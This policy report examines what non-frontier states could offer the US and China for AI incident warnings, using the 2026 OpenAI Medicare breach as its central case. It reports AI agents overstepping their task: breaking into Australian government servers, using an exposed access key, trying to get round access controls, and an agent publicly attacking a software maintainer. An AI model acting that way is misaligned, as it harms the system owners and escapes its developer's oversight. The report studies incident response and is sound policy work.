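# What non-frontier states can offer the United States and China in exchange for warnings of AI incidents

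## Who could give a warning, and what they must disclose today

An incident warning is a message from one state telling another about an AI incident early enough for the second state to protect itself. Companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI systems, and people all over the world use them, so a failure in either country can do damage in states that build no such systems. Those states have a strong interest in being warned quickly but no obvious way to insist on it.

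Non-frontier states can bargain for warnings of AI incidents by offering access to their markets, support in international institutions, data from their own networks, or help in stopping an incident once it spreads. It is unclear whether any of these is worth enough to Washington or Beijing, because a warning can give away secrets, invite lawsuits and help a rival. Before deciding what to offer, a government needs to know who would have the information and how much of it the law already requires them to disclose.

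### Terms

A frontier state is one whose companies or agencies build the most capable AI systems. At present there are two, the United States and China. Any other state is a non-frontier state, and so is a bloc such as the European Union. Non-frontier states range from the United Kingdom, which has a government institute that tests the strongest models, to countries with no AI industry. A middle power is a non-frontier state with enough economic or diplomatic weight to bargain, such as Australia, Japan or the United Kingdom.

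Regulators often identify "frontier" models by the amount of computation used to train them. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Geneva Centre for Security Policy commentary, gives roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as the reference point in South Korea's AI law, and a similar figure for the top tier in a Chinese standards framework.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, escapes its developer's control, is stolen, or comes close to any of these. Near misses matter because a state that hears about one can prepare for a similar event that isn't averted.

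Such events cross borders easily. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the example of Kimi, a Chinese model, sending sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, an American AI developer. Non-frontier states are also exposed. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

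### How the news travels

The developer usually learns of an AI incident first, because its staff run the model and its computers keep the records of what the model did. The developer's government may learn next, if the company reports the incident or an agency picks up signs of it. Other states learn last, from that government, the company or the press, or by finding the damage in their own systems.

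When a government is itself the user, it can learn of an incident before the developer does. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that US forces came close to intercepting a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in the spring of 2026. An AI-assisted intelligence report had falsely suggested that the ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials read the report more closely. In a case like that, the armed forces know first and have strong reasons to keep quiet.

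The likely source of a warning changes again with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer may never see what a copy does on someone else's machine, and the first person to notice trouble could be a network administrator in Jakarta. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so Beijing may have little to pass on about them even if it wants to help.

Governments may not know what their own private companies have built, because the companies hold the records and officials mostly see what the companies show them. Bessent thinks this happened in China. "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are," he told Axios, according to Brown. This is an American official's guess about Beijing, so it is weak evidence about China. He is a better source on the United States, where he said that government reviews of new models are voluntary and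 that "the people at the labs" have to accept responsibility.

Sometimes a developer tells a foreign body directly. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes how Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic gave access to 12 partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute also got access and published an evaluation. Anthropic offered access to the EU after talks, and reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. Most other governments got nothing. Anthropic was disclosing what a model could do, not an incident, but the case shows that a company can itself be a source of warnings and that, at present, it chooses whom to tell.

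### What the June 2026 executive order adds

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", tells federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before release. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. BGR adds that the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", which happens before public release. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives 1 August 2026 as the agencies' deadline for the design.

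The testing is about hacking. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* explains that agencies including the Treasury, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency are to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or permit requirements, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses. However, Bessent said in October that the administration reserves the right to intervene if a lab presses on despite safety concerns.

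Testing models in advance would improve warnings, but only in a limited way. If a company lost control of a model it had already let the agencies test, the agencies would know roughly which systems the model could break into and could tell another government what to protect. Without the test, they would have to start from the company's description during the crisis.

But officials can know what a model can do without knowing what it has done. The 30 days also come late in a model's development. OpenAI's model entered the Australian service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, when government testers may not yet have seen a model. Because the order focuses on cybersecurity, it will also produce less information about other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. And because the benchmarking is classified, American officials would presumably have to clear the results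 before sharing them with a country such as Japan.

### What developers must report at home

Reporting duties in the United States come from the states. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, a condition missing from GCSP's summary of the law. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Under this definition, an incident in which a model entered a foreign government's database without authorization but injured no one would probably not qualify.

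SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If somebody's life is in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The office may pass reports on to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but the statute does not require it to tell a foreign state.

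New York's RAISE Act gives developers less time to report an incident, about 72 hours. It too requires them to report only to the state government, which put oversight in its Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect at the start of 2027.

GCSP writes that China's frameworks require rapid reporting of serious incidents, but gives no deadline or recipient. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report the more serious cases to the internet regulator or the police within one to four hours, depending on the kind of operator. These rules cover hacked or broken networks, whatever the cause, so they apply to an AI incident only when it takes that form. The deadlines are much shorter than any in the American laws, but the rules are meant to inform Chinese authorities, and a neighbouring country benefits only if Beijing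 decides to share the reports.

Suppose a developer discovers on a Monday morning that one of its models has broken into computers abroad, and the event meets the definitions in both the New York and California laws. The developer must tell New York by Thursday morning, but California might not hear until the Tuesday two weeks later. Either state may then tell Washington, which handles foreign relations, and Washington may tell Canberra. Only the developer's report is compulsory, and even that is optional if the incident falls outside both laws' definitions.

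These duties may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. If those included SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the effect on foreign governments would depend on what replaced them. A federal reporting duty could be an improvement, because reports would go to the government that can send a warning abroad.

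GCSP proposes a common definition of a critical incident and a common reporting window of about 72 hours, by analogy with aviation and nuclear power. These would make the rules easier to compare, but would not by themselves help an official in a non-frontier state, because nobody has to send her the report. Her government can require reports from companies that sell in its market, as the EU has done, but that does not oblige the frontier state to share what it knows.

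### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two frontier states have meanwhile agreed to warn each other. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes their first government dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, and an understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi later that year that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

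On 20 September 2026, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan and suggested that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. China did not answer at once. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Greer ruled out discussing export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

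Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a post for the Institute for Security and Technology published on the last day, said the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Within hours the White House announced an AI agreement of sorts, and Beijing followed. The seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, commits the countries in one sentence to an AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) called the Chinese statement "light on details".

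The White House text instead refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com. Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI, so this may just be branding. It could still cause trouble if American officials came to read the term as covering only the most powerful systems and Chinese officials did not.

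Little has become public since then about how the channel would work. A week after the summit, Bessent told Axios that he "plans to propose" a notification process, which suggests that the leaders had agreed on little beyond having a channel. On 10 November he told a New York gala that the two sides would alert each other to serious incidents involving the most powerful systems, according to The Yeshiva World's *Bessent Unveils New U.S.-China Channel On “Superintelligence”*. A week later, EconoTimes still found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who had warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

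Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement is worthwhile, but it does not settle when anyone should warn others of an AI incident.

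### Where this leaves everyone else

Third countries have no stated role in the channel. Both governments describe it as bilateral, and Bessent justified it by the need for transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". The announcements don't commit either side to share what it learns with other countries. If an American model attacked a Chinese bank and a Thai one on the same day, Washington might warn only Beijing.

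Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists "the expansion to international cooperation" among the issues that the two governments still need to address. TechSpot quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, calling the notification mechanism a precedent that other countries may follow. Chatham House suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or the UK could host informal back channels for use in a crisis.

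The channel's terms are awkward for a non-frontier state that hopes to join on the same footing. Because chips are not up for negotiation, each side offers warnings in exchange for warnings. A country with no frontier developers has few warnings to give, so it would have to offer something else.

Chatham House describes how middle powers could offer public data, energy or preferential treatment to an American or Chinese company in return for access to its best models or help building data centres. OpenAI already gives partner countries such benefits, including nationwide chatbot access in the United Arab Emirates. Neither these deals nor the US-China channel provides incident warnings in exchange for anything a non-frontier state supplies. Chatham House is cautious even about trading for access, because a country that sides with one superpower may still lack the strongest models in a crisis.

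## Deciding what warning to ask for

In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The prime minister's office found out three months later. In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) includes a timeline precise enough to show where the delays occurred, which makes the breach a useful case for officials deciding what warnings to ask for.

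### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked an experimental, internal-only model how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products and was supposed to use published statistics, according to Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). When it had trouble finding the figure, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4am and 5am on 19 June, it found a way to run instructions on the Services Australia server through the public interface, without a password. It read program files and settings and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it saw anyone's medical records.

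OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach at the time. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company then searched its earlier training runs for other incidents. Its security team had written up the Medicare breach by 12 August. At 2.42am on 10 September, Canberra time, the team emailed a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff were supposed to check the inbox daily, but did not read the message until 2.12pm the next day, almost 36 hours later.

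They spent the following Monday and Tuesday confirming that the flaw was real. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, on that Tuesday, 15 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email.

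| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI, by monitoring its models; Australia, by monitoring its server |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| Email sent to email read | 10 to 11 September | 1.5 | OpenAI, by choosing a better address; Services Australia, by watching the inbox |
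| Email read to prime minister's office | 11 to 19 September | 7.5 | Australia |

OpenAI sent nothing for the first 83 of the 92 days. For 54 of those days the company apparently didn't know about the activity, so no request from Canberra would have helped. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught it and paged staff. If that is right, this part of the delay will be much shorter next time.

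The 29-day delay is harder to excuse, and it may have been longer, since OpenAI may have made its record before 12 August. The company said it waited because it wanted to give the government a full account, as Smalley and Greig report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). It conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The main purpose of a good request is to shorten this delay.

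Australia controls most of the last nine days. They are a small part of the total, but an Australian official can cut them without anyone else's consent. They would also matter far more if the sender were quick, because a warning sent from San Francisco within an hour is not much use if it then takes nine days to get through the government in Canberra.

Sources differ on the date of the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave 18 June, but ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story, has him giving 18 July, which is probably a mistake. The tabled documents place the breach before dawn on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco. A day makes no difference over three months, but it would with a 24-hour deadline, so a request should specify the time zone.

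### How much to ask for

A request for warnings has to specify which events call for a warning, how fast it must arrive, who sends it, who receives it, and what it contains. OpenAI and the Australian government seem not to have agreed on any of these in advance, so OpenAI's staff decided all five themselves. It is best to decide the content first, because a short message can travel faster and through more people than a long one.

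The least a country can ask for is a protective notice, which gives the signs to look for and the fix. For the Medicare portal, three sentences might have been enough to explain that the public reporting interface would execute instructions from strangers, describe the requests to look for in the logs and the stray test file to look for on the server, and advise taking the portal offline until it was repaired. The notice would not have needed to name OpenAI or mention AI. With it, Services Australia could have closed the portal in August, and other agencies with similar software could have checked theirs. But Services Australia could not have learned from the notice who had got in or whether the intruder was likely to come back.

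An event notice adds what happened, when and where. Staff can then check the logs for the right hour, work out what the intruder took, decide whether they must inform the public, and look at neighbouring systems. Checking neighbouring systems would have mattered here, because the September email dealt with one agency, while OpenAI's later statement covered four Australian bodies. These included the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria, where agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system.

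A full account covers which model was involved and how and why it acted as it did. It lets a government judge whether the same thing will happen again, press for particular changes and write sensible rules. For example, Australian officials learned from OpenAI's account that the model had been working on an ordinary research question with live internet access, so they know what to ask developers to restrict. A government can also use a full account to build a prosecution. Albanese's inquiry was to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, so developers' lawyers probably know that a full account could be used against their clients.

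Each grade burdens the sender more than the one below it, which is a reason to ask for the lowest grade that meets the need and to ask for the grades separately. OpenAI knew about the flaw by 12 August but waited until it could explain the whole incident, leaving the flaw open to anyone else who found it. Services Australia could still confirm the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the model got in. A protective notice needs no investigation into the model's behaviour, so OpenAI had little reason to delay one.

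In its email, OpenAI described the flaw and what its model had done, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email, according to Bot Mutiny. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing that day.

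But the email also contained what looks like a mistake. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords and keys. In its statement of 28 September, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the first message might have left its passwords unchanged for weeks. Early warnings will often be wrong, so a request should ask for corrections as the sender learns more. It should also promise not to hold an honest early error against the sender, who will otherwise wait until every detail is certain. Under the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, states similarly notify at once and add to the notice as they learn more.

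### Which events should trigger a warning

A country would not get warnings of every AI incident even if it asked for them, so it has to choose which to request. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to choose, using eight criteria drawn from existing AI laws and from the rules for disease outbreaks, banking failures, aviation and nuclear accidents. An assessor works through the criteria, then labels the incident "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if other countries should get information or support, or "discard" if no international response is necessary.

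| Criterion | What the assessor asks | The Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did an AI system help cause it? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example as a military matter? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | Arguable |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | Probably, with Hugging Face and the other Australian sites |
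| 5a. Harm category | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred? | Yes, a security breach |
| 5b. Severity | Does the harm reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | No |
| 6. Cross-border spread | Does containing it take several countries? | Hardly; Australia could close the portal alone once it knew |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | No |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident expose a weakness that matters elsewhere? | Yes |

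An incident that meets criterion 3 leads straight to "escalate", even if it has harmed no one. So does severe harm that spreads across borders. A near miss, or an incident that matters abroad but isn't severe, leads to "alert". Incidents that fail the first two criteria, or trigger neither response, are discarded.

The Medicare breach is an alert unless OpenAI is judged to have lost control of its model. In the ordinary sense it did, since the model did things that nobody had authorised and nobody at the company noticed for weeks. But OpenAI could presumably have switched the model off at any moment, so it did not lose control in the narrower sense of being unable to stop it. The framework's test cases favour the narrower reading. In one, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and Gomez and colleagues classified this as loss of control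 but still graded it an alert.

That agent's case was one of ten incidents on which they tried the criteria. For each, they asked whether the framework would have triggered, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. Then they varied details, such as the number of countries involved, to see what changed the result. Five incidents came out as "escalate", including a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool and a flood of sexualised fake images from the chatbot Grok. Two came out as "alert": the agent's case and an exposed database at Moltbook, an AI agent platform, from which security researchers took about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes. Little harm resulted, but a criminal could have done great damage with the same access. The Medicare breach resembles both alerts, because an agent acted outside its task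 and a poorly secured system could have exposed more than it did.

An official might still want to hear about some of the three incidents marked "discard". Military targeting systems were discarded at criterion 2, and the intelligence error that nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship presumably would be too. A country on a busy shipping route that worries about events like that one will have to ask for those warnings through its defence ministry.

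The exercise covered only ten cases, and Gomez and colleagues both designed the criteria and judged the cases. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The exercise is good for finding gaps in written rules, but it can't show whether a duty officer at 3am would apply them in the same way.

Its most useful result is that rules that wait for confirmed harm can delay reports until it is too late to act. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require developers to report only after harm occurs. But a developer whose model weights have leaked knows about the leak and may never see the harm, which happens on someone else's computers. The people who could see the harm don't know about the leak. By the time anyone connects the two, the chance to intervene may have passed. Gomez and colleagues propose reporting before harm occurs when severe and irreversible harm is likely,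 there is little time to act, and no single party can see the whole chain of events. They cite the World Health Organization's rules, which require notification of even a single case of smallpox.

A warning sent after harm is confirmed inside a country's borders adds little, because the country usually knows already. Under the near-miss criterion, OpenAI would have owed Australia an alert in mid-August, as soon as it understood what had happened.

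Triggers therefore have to describe what the developer can see. On 12 August, OpenAI could easily have answered "did our model run commands on an outside computer without permission?" but would have struggled with "did this cause serious harm in Australia?" In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend mapping who can observe what at each stage before writing the rule.

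The three outcomes fit the three grades of content fairly well. An alert would call for a protective notice to any country with the same weakness, and an event notice to those whose systems the model entered. Escalation would justify an event notice to every country at risk and a full account later.

### When the clock starts, and who sends the message

If a 72-hour limit like New York's had run from OpenAI's internal record, Services Australia would have received its email by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The limit should run from when the developer's staff first have good reason to believe an incident took place. If it runs from the end of their investigation, a slow investigation postpones the deadline. Each grade can also have its own limit, perhaps three days for a protective notice and a month for a full account.

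The company can usually send a warning sooner than its government can, because it has the facts. OpenAI wrote directly to Services Australia, and the tabled documents show no embassy involvement. A direct warning doesn't have to wait for officials in Washington to approve the text. But it depends on the company's goodwill, and the company decides which incidents to disclose. OpenAI decided that its agents' activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its own criterion for disclosure, although the agents had tried and failed to get round access controls there. A government might well have decided otherwise.

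A frontier government can add some authority to a warning, and it can extend warnings to developers that would rather say nothing. A non-frontier state may want Washington only to instruct American developers to write directly to a named foreign office, with a copy to a federal agency. The state would then not have to wait for the federal government to discover, assess and declassify anything.

This would be harder to arrange with Beijing. Rules China issued in 2021 forbid anyone who finds an unpublished flaw in a network product from reporting it to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A Chinese developer whose model finds a flaw like the one in the Medicare portal could break the law by reporting it to a foreign cyber agency. A state would probably have to ask the Chinese government either for an exemption or for warnings from CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency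 response team (CERT).

New disclosure practices may change some of what a state needs to ask for. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI pledges to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Australia's government has accepted a review's advice to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting, though this creates no duty yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

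### Who picks up the phone

OpenAI chose a poor address for its email, and Albanese complained about it, but it is fair to ask which address the company should have used. Services Australia has a security operations centre with analysts on duty around the clock, and they worked on the flaw overnight once they knew about it. The email went to a different inbox, where it waited a day and a half. OpenAI either did not know how to reach the analysts or did not try.

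A contact point is a desk that another country or company can reach at any hour. It needs a phone number as well as an email address, and someone on duty who can wake other people up. The International Health Regulations and the nuclear accident convention both require states to keep a contact point available at all times. The national CERT is the natural choice for AI incidents because it already receives reports of cyber attacks and knows whom to call at each agency. If a country gives out several addresses, senders will sometimes pick the wrong one.

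The desk must also be able to tell a real warning from a hoax. A message from a stranger who says their AI has broken into your server looks much like the start of a scam, and Services Australia's staff were right to check it. If the two sides exchange names and cryptographic keys beforehand, staff can check the flaw without first having to establish who sent the warning.

The desk then needs a written list of who should be told what, and within how many hours. Five days passed before the Australian Signals Directorate heard, and nine before the AI Safety Institute did, although the institute presumably employs people who understand how agents behave. The list would take little work to write. The desk should also call the sender back the same day, since the first message will leave out something important. Sending a test warning twice a year would show whether this works.

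### Limits on passing it on

A sender will want to know who else is going to read the message. Cyber security teams commonly handle this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains. The sender picks the label:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER lets them share with people in their own organisation and its clients who need to know. TLP:AMBER+STRICT leaves out the clients.
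- TLP:GREEN lets them share with their wider professional community, but not in public.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

Anyone who wants to share a message more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender first. The labels have no legal force, but they work because people who ignore them stop getting messages.

Green is usually right for a protective notice, because a fix does the most good when everyone with the same software hears about it. An event notice might be amber, and a full account might be red, at least at first.

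The middle labels cause trouble when the recipient is a government, because nobody has said which parts of the government count as the "organisation". If OpenAI had marked its email AMBER+STRICT, a cautious lawyer might have told Services Australia not to share it with the Australian Signals Directorate. It would also have been unclear whether the federal government could tell the governments of New South Wales and Victoria, whose systems OpenAI's agents had also reached. The request should list the bodies that count as insiders and specify whether they include neighbours such as New Zealand.

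Labels also don't override domestic law. FIRST's definitions state that they are not meant to affect freedom of information rules. A coloured label would not have kept OpenAI's email out of the press, or stopped a large bundle of correspondence from going before parliament after a senator's request. A country that wants frank warnings may have to exempt them from release for some period, and it should tell the sender if it can't. The tabled correspondence also shows Australian staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. The two sides could agree to give each other a day's notice before going public.

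### Requests that fail

The most common mistake will probably be asking for too much. Suppose Australia asked to be told every time an American model did something unauthorised on an Australian system. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of runs, and agents run into access restrictions all the time. The company would either ignore the request or comply by sending thousands of emails to an agency that took 36 hours to open one. A request this broad would also give a reluctant government an easy reason to refuse it entirely.

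A quarterly report would suit ongoing harms better than an emergency line. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This harm is serious and crosses borders, so a trigger that covered it would be on permanently. Gomez and colleagues suggest tracking such harms against a baseline and reporting unusual changes.

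Other requests fail because the two sides interpret the threshold differently. Words such as "serious" allow this, as does "SI incident", the White House's term in its agreement with China. High numerical thresholds are clearer but can exclude nearly every incident. One of SB 53's thresholds is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the Medicare breach fell far below it. The EU's rules for banks are in between, with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or effects in two member states. Before signing anything, officials from both sides could separately grade a dozen past incidents against the proposed threshold, then revise its wording where their grades differ.

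A request small enough to succeed might be for an American developer to warn the national CERT's duty desk within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one of its models has run commands without permission on a computer in Australia. The developer would describe the flaw, the signs of entry and the fix in a message marked TLP:GREEN, and correct it as it learned more. This would have covered the Medicare breach, but probably not the exposed access key in Victoria, because the agents there only ran queries. The health department would surely have wanted to know about that key.

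## Working out what a warning costs the state that gives it

The disclosure cost of a warning is what a frontier state loses by giving it, through exposed secrets, legal liability, a damaged reputation or a smaller advantage over rivals. Even a three-sentence notice about a flaw in someone else's web portal has some disclosure cost. An official who wants warnings needs a rough estimate of this cost to judge whether her offer is generous or far too small. She also needs to know who bears it, because some of the losses fall on the developer and not on its government, and a trade concession that pleases Washington doesn't reduce a company's legal risk.

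### Capabilities and weaknesses

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a Senate committee that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, attributing the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency. Twelve days later an unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours during joint testing by Anthropic and US intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*). *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) stresses that the agencies were testing their own defences and that nobody claims an outsider got in.

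This was a test, not an AI incident, but it shows two secrets that Washington would be afraid of giving away. One is that an American model can find such flaws quickly, and the other is that the classified systems have them. The first was probably not worth much, since more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models are good at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". If they are right, a rival can get similar tools elsewhere, which makes the second secret more valuable, because anyone who learns which systems have flaws can start looking for them.

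The same problem arises with ordinary commercial software, which many governments share. A country that runs the same program as the Pentagon would gain a lot from an early warning, but the Pentagon will want to repair its own copies first. If a warning about an unrepaired flaw leaks, attackers could be using it within hours. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's staff gave Mythos flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel that had become public after its training data ended. Mythos wrote its first working demonstration of a Windows attack in 31 minutes. It could crash the machine with 18 of the 21 kernel flaws, and it built eight distinct exploits, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours.

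The developer has separate worries. Around the time of Warner's remark, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a potential security issue. Anthropic thought the order unwarranted but complied by switching the models off for all its customers. Another developer with a problem to report may well fear a similar order.

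It is less obvious that a frontier state loses when its rival learns how capable it is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied this with a formal model. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology. Each has a research capability x, which the model draws at random, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is k = x − s. The chance that state 1 wins is

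e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how reliably a lead turns into a win. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 20. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. A state values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe win at 1 − η, where η measures enmity.

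Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled races in which states know no one's capability, only their own, or their own and their rival's. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners on safety to get ahead. The first effect is stronger unless a small lead is very likely to settle the race, so openness usually makes disaster less likely. American officials who think the race with China is close and that a small lead will settle it believe they are in that exception, so under the model they have a reason to keep quiet.

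The model has only two states and one race, and it concerns general knowledge about capabilities, which is much more than an incident warning would reveal. Beijing learns nothing from a warning to Canberra unless it leaks. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of competing firms, gives a reason to tell rivals when a developer has halted a model after an accident. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only if the others did, but firms that can't see clearly whether their rivals have stopped end up in a war of attrition. News of a halt could help the others to stop too, although they could also use the pause to catch up.

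### Intelligence sources

A frontier state may know about an AI incident through spying. Suppose American intelligence learned from intercepted messages that a Chinese developer had lost control of a model that Thai banks use. If Washington warned Bangkok, it might also reveal to Beijing that the messages had been intercepted.

Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, describe a disclosure dilemma. Sharing information would do some good, but others will then change their behaviour in ways that hurt the state that shared it. They call this harm "adaptation costs". Their best-known example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles. This won support for President Kennedy and put pressure on Moscow, but it also taught the Soviets how American intelligence worked. In 1963 the CIA's director circulated a damage assessment concluding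 that the disclosures had impaired US collection. In 1978 Washington had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear programme, but did not share them.

A similar case has already arisen with AI. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) includes among its test cases the Pravda network, more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence that planted propaganda where AI developers collect training data. In one audit, ten major chatbots repeated its stories 33% of the time. Investigators identified the incident through national intelligence, journalism and media audits, not through the AI systems' own records. An intelligence agency that contributed to such a finding would consider carefully what else a warning would reveal.

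Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international body that can keep secrets. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) examines intelligence about nuclear proliferation, using new data on disclosures and all known proliferation cases. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a political science website, states shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency after it became better at protecting it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The result is encouraging, but other things in nuclear politics were changing at the same time. It also comes from a single agency with inspectors and decades of practice, and no similar body exists for AI incidents.

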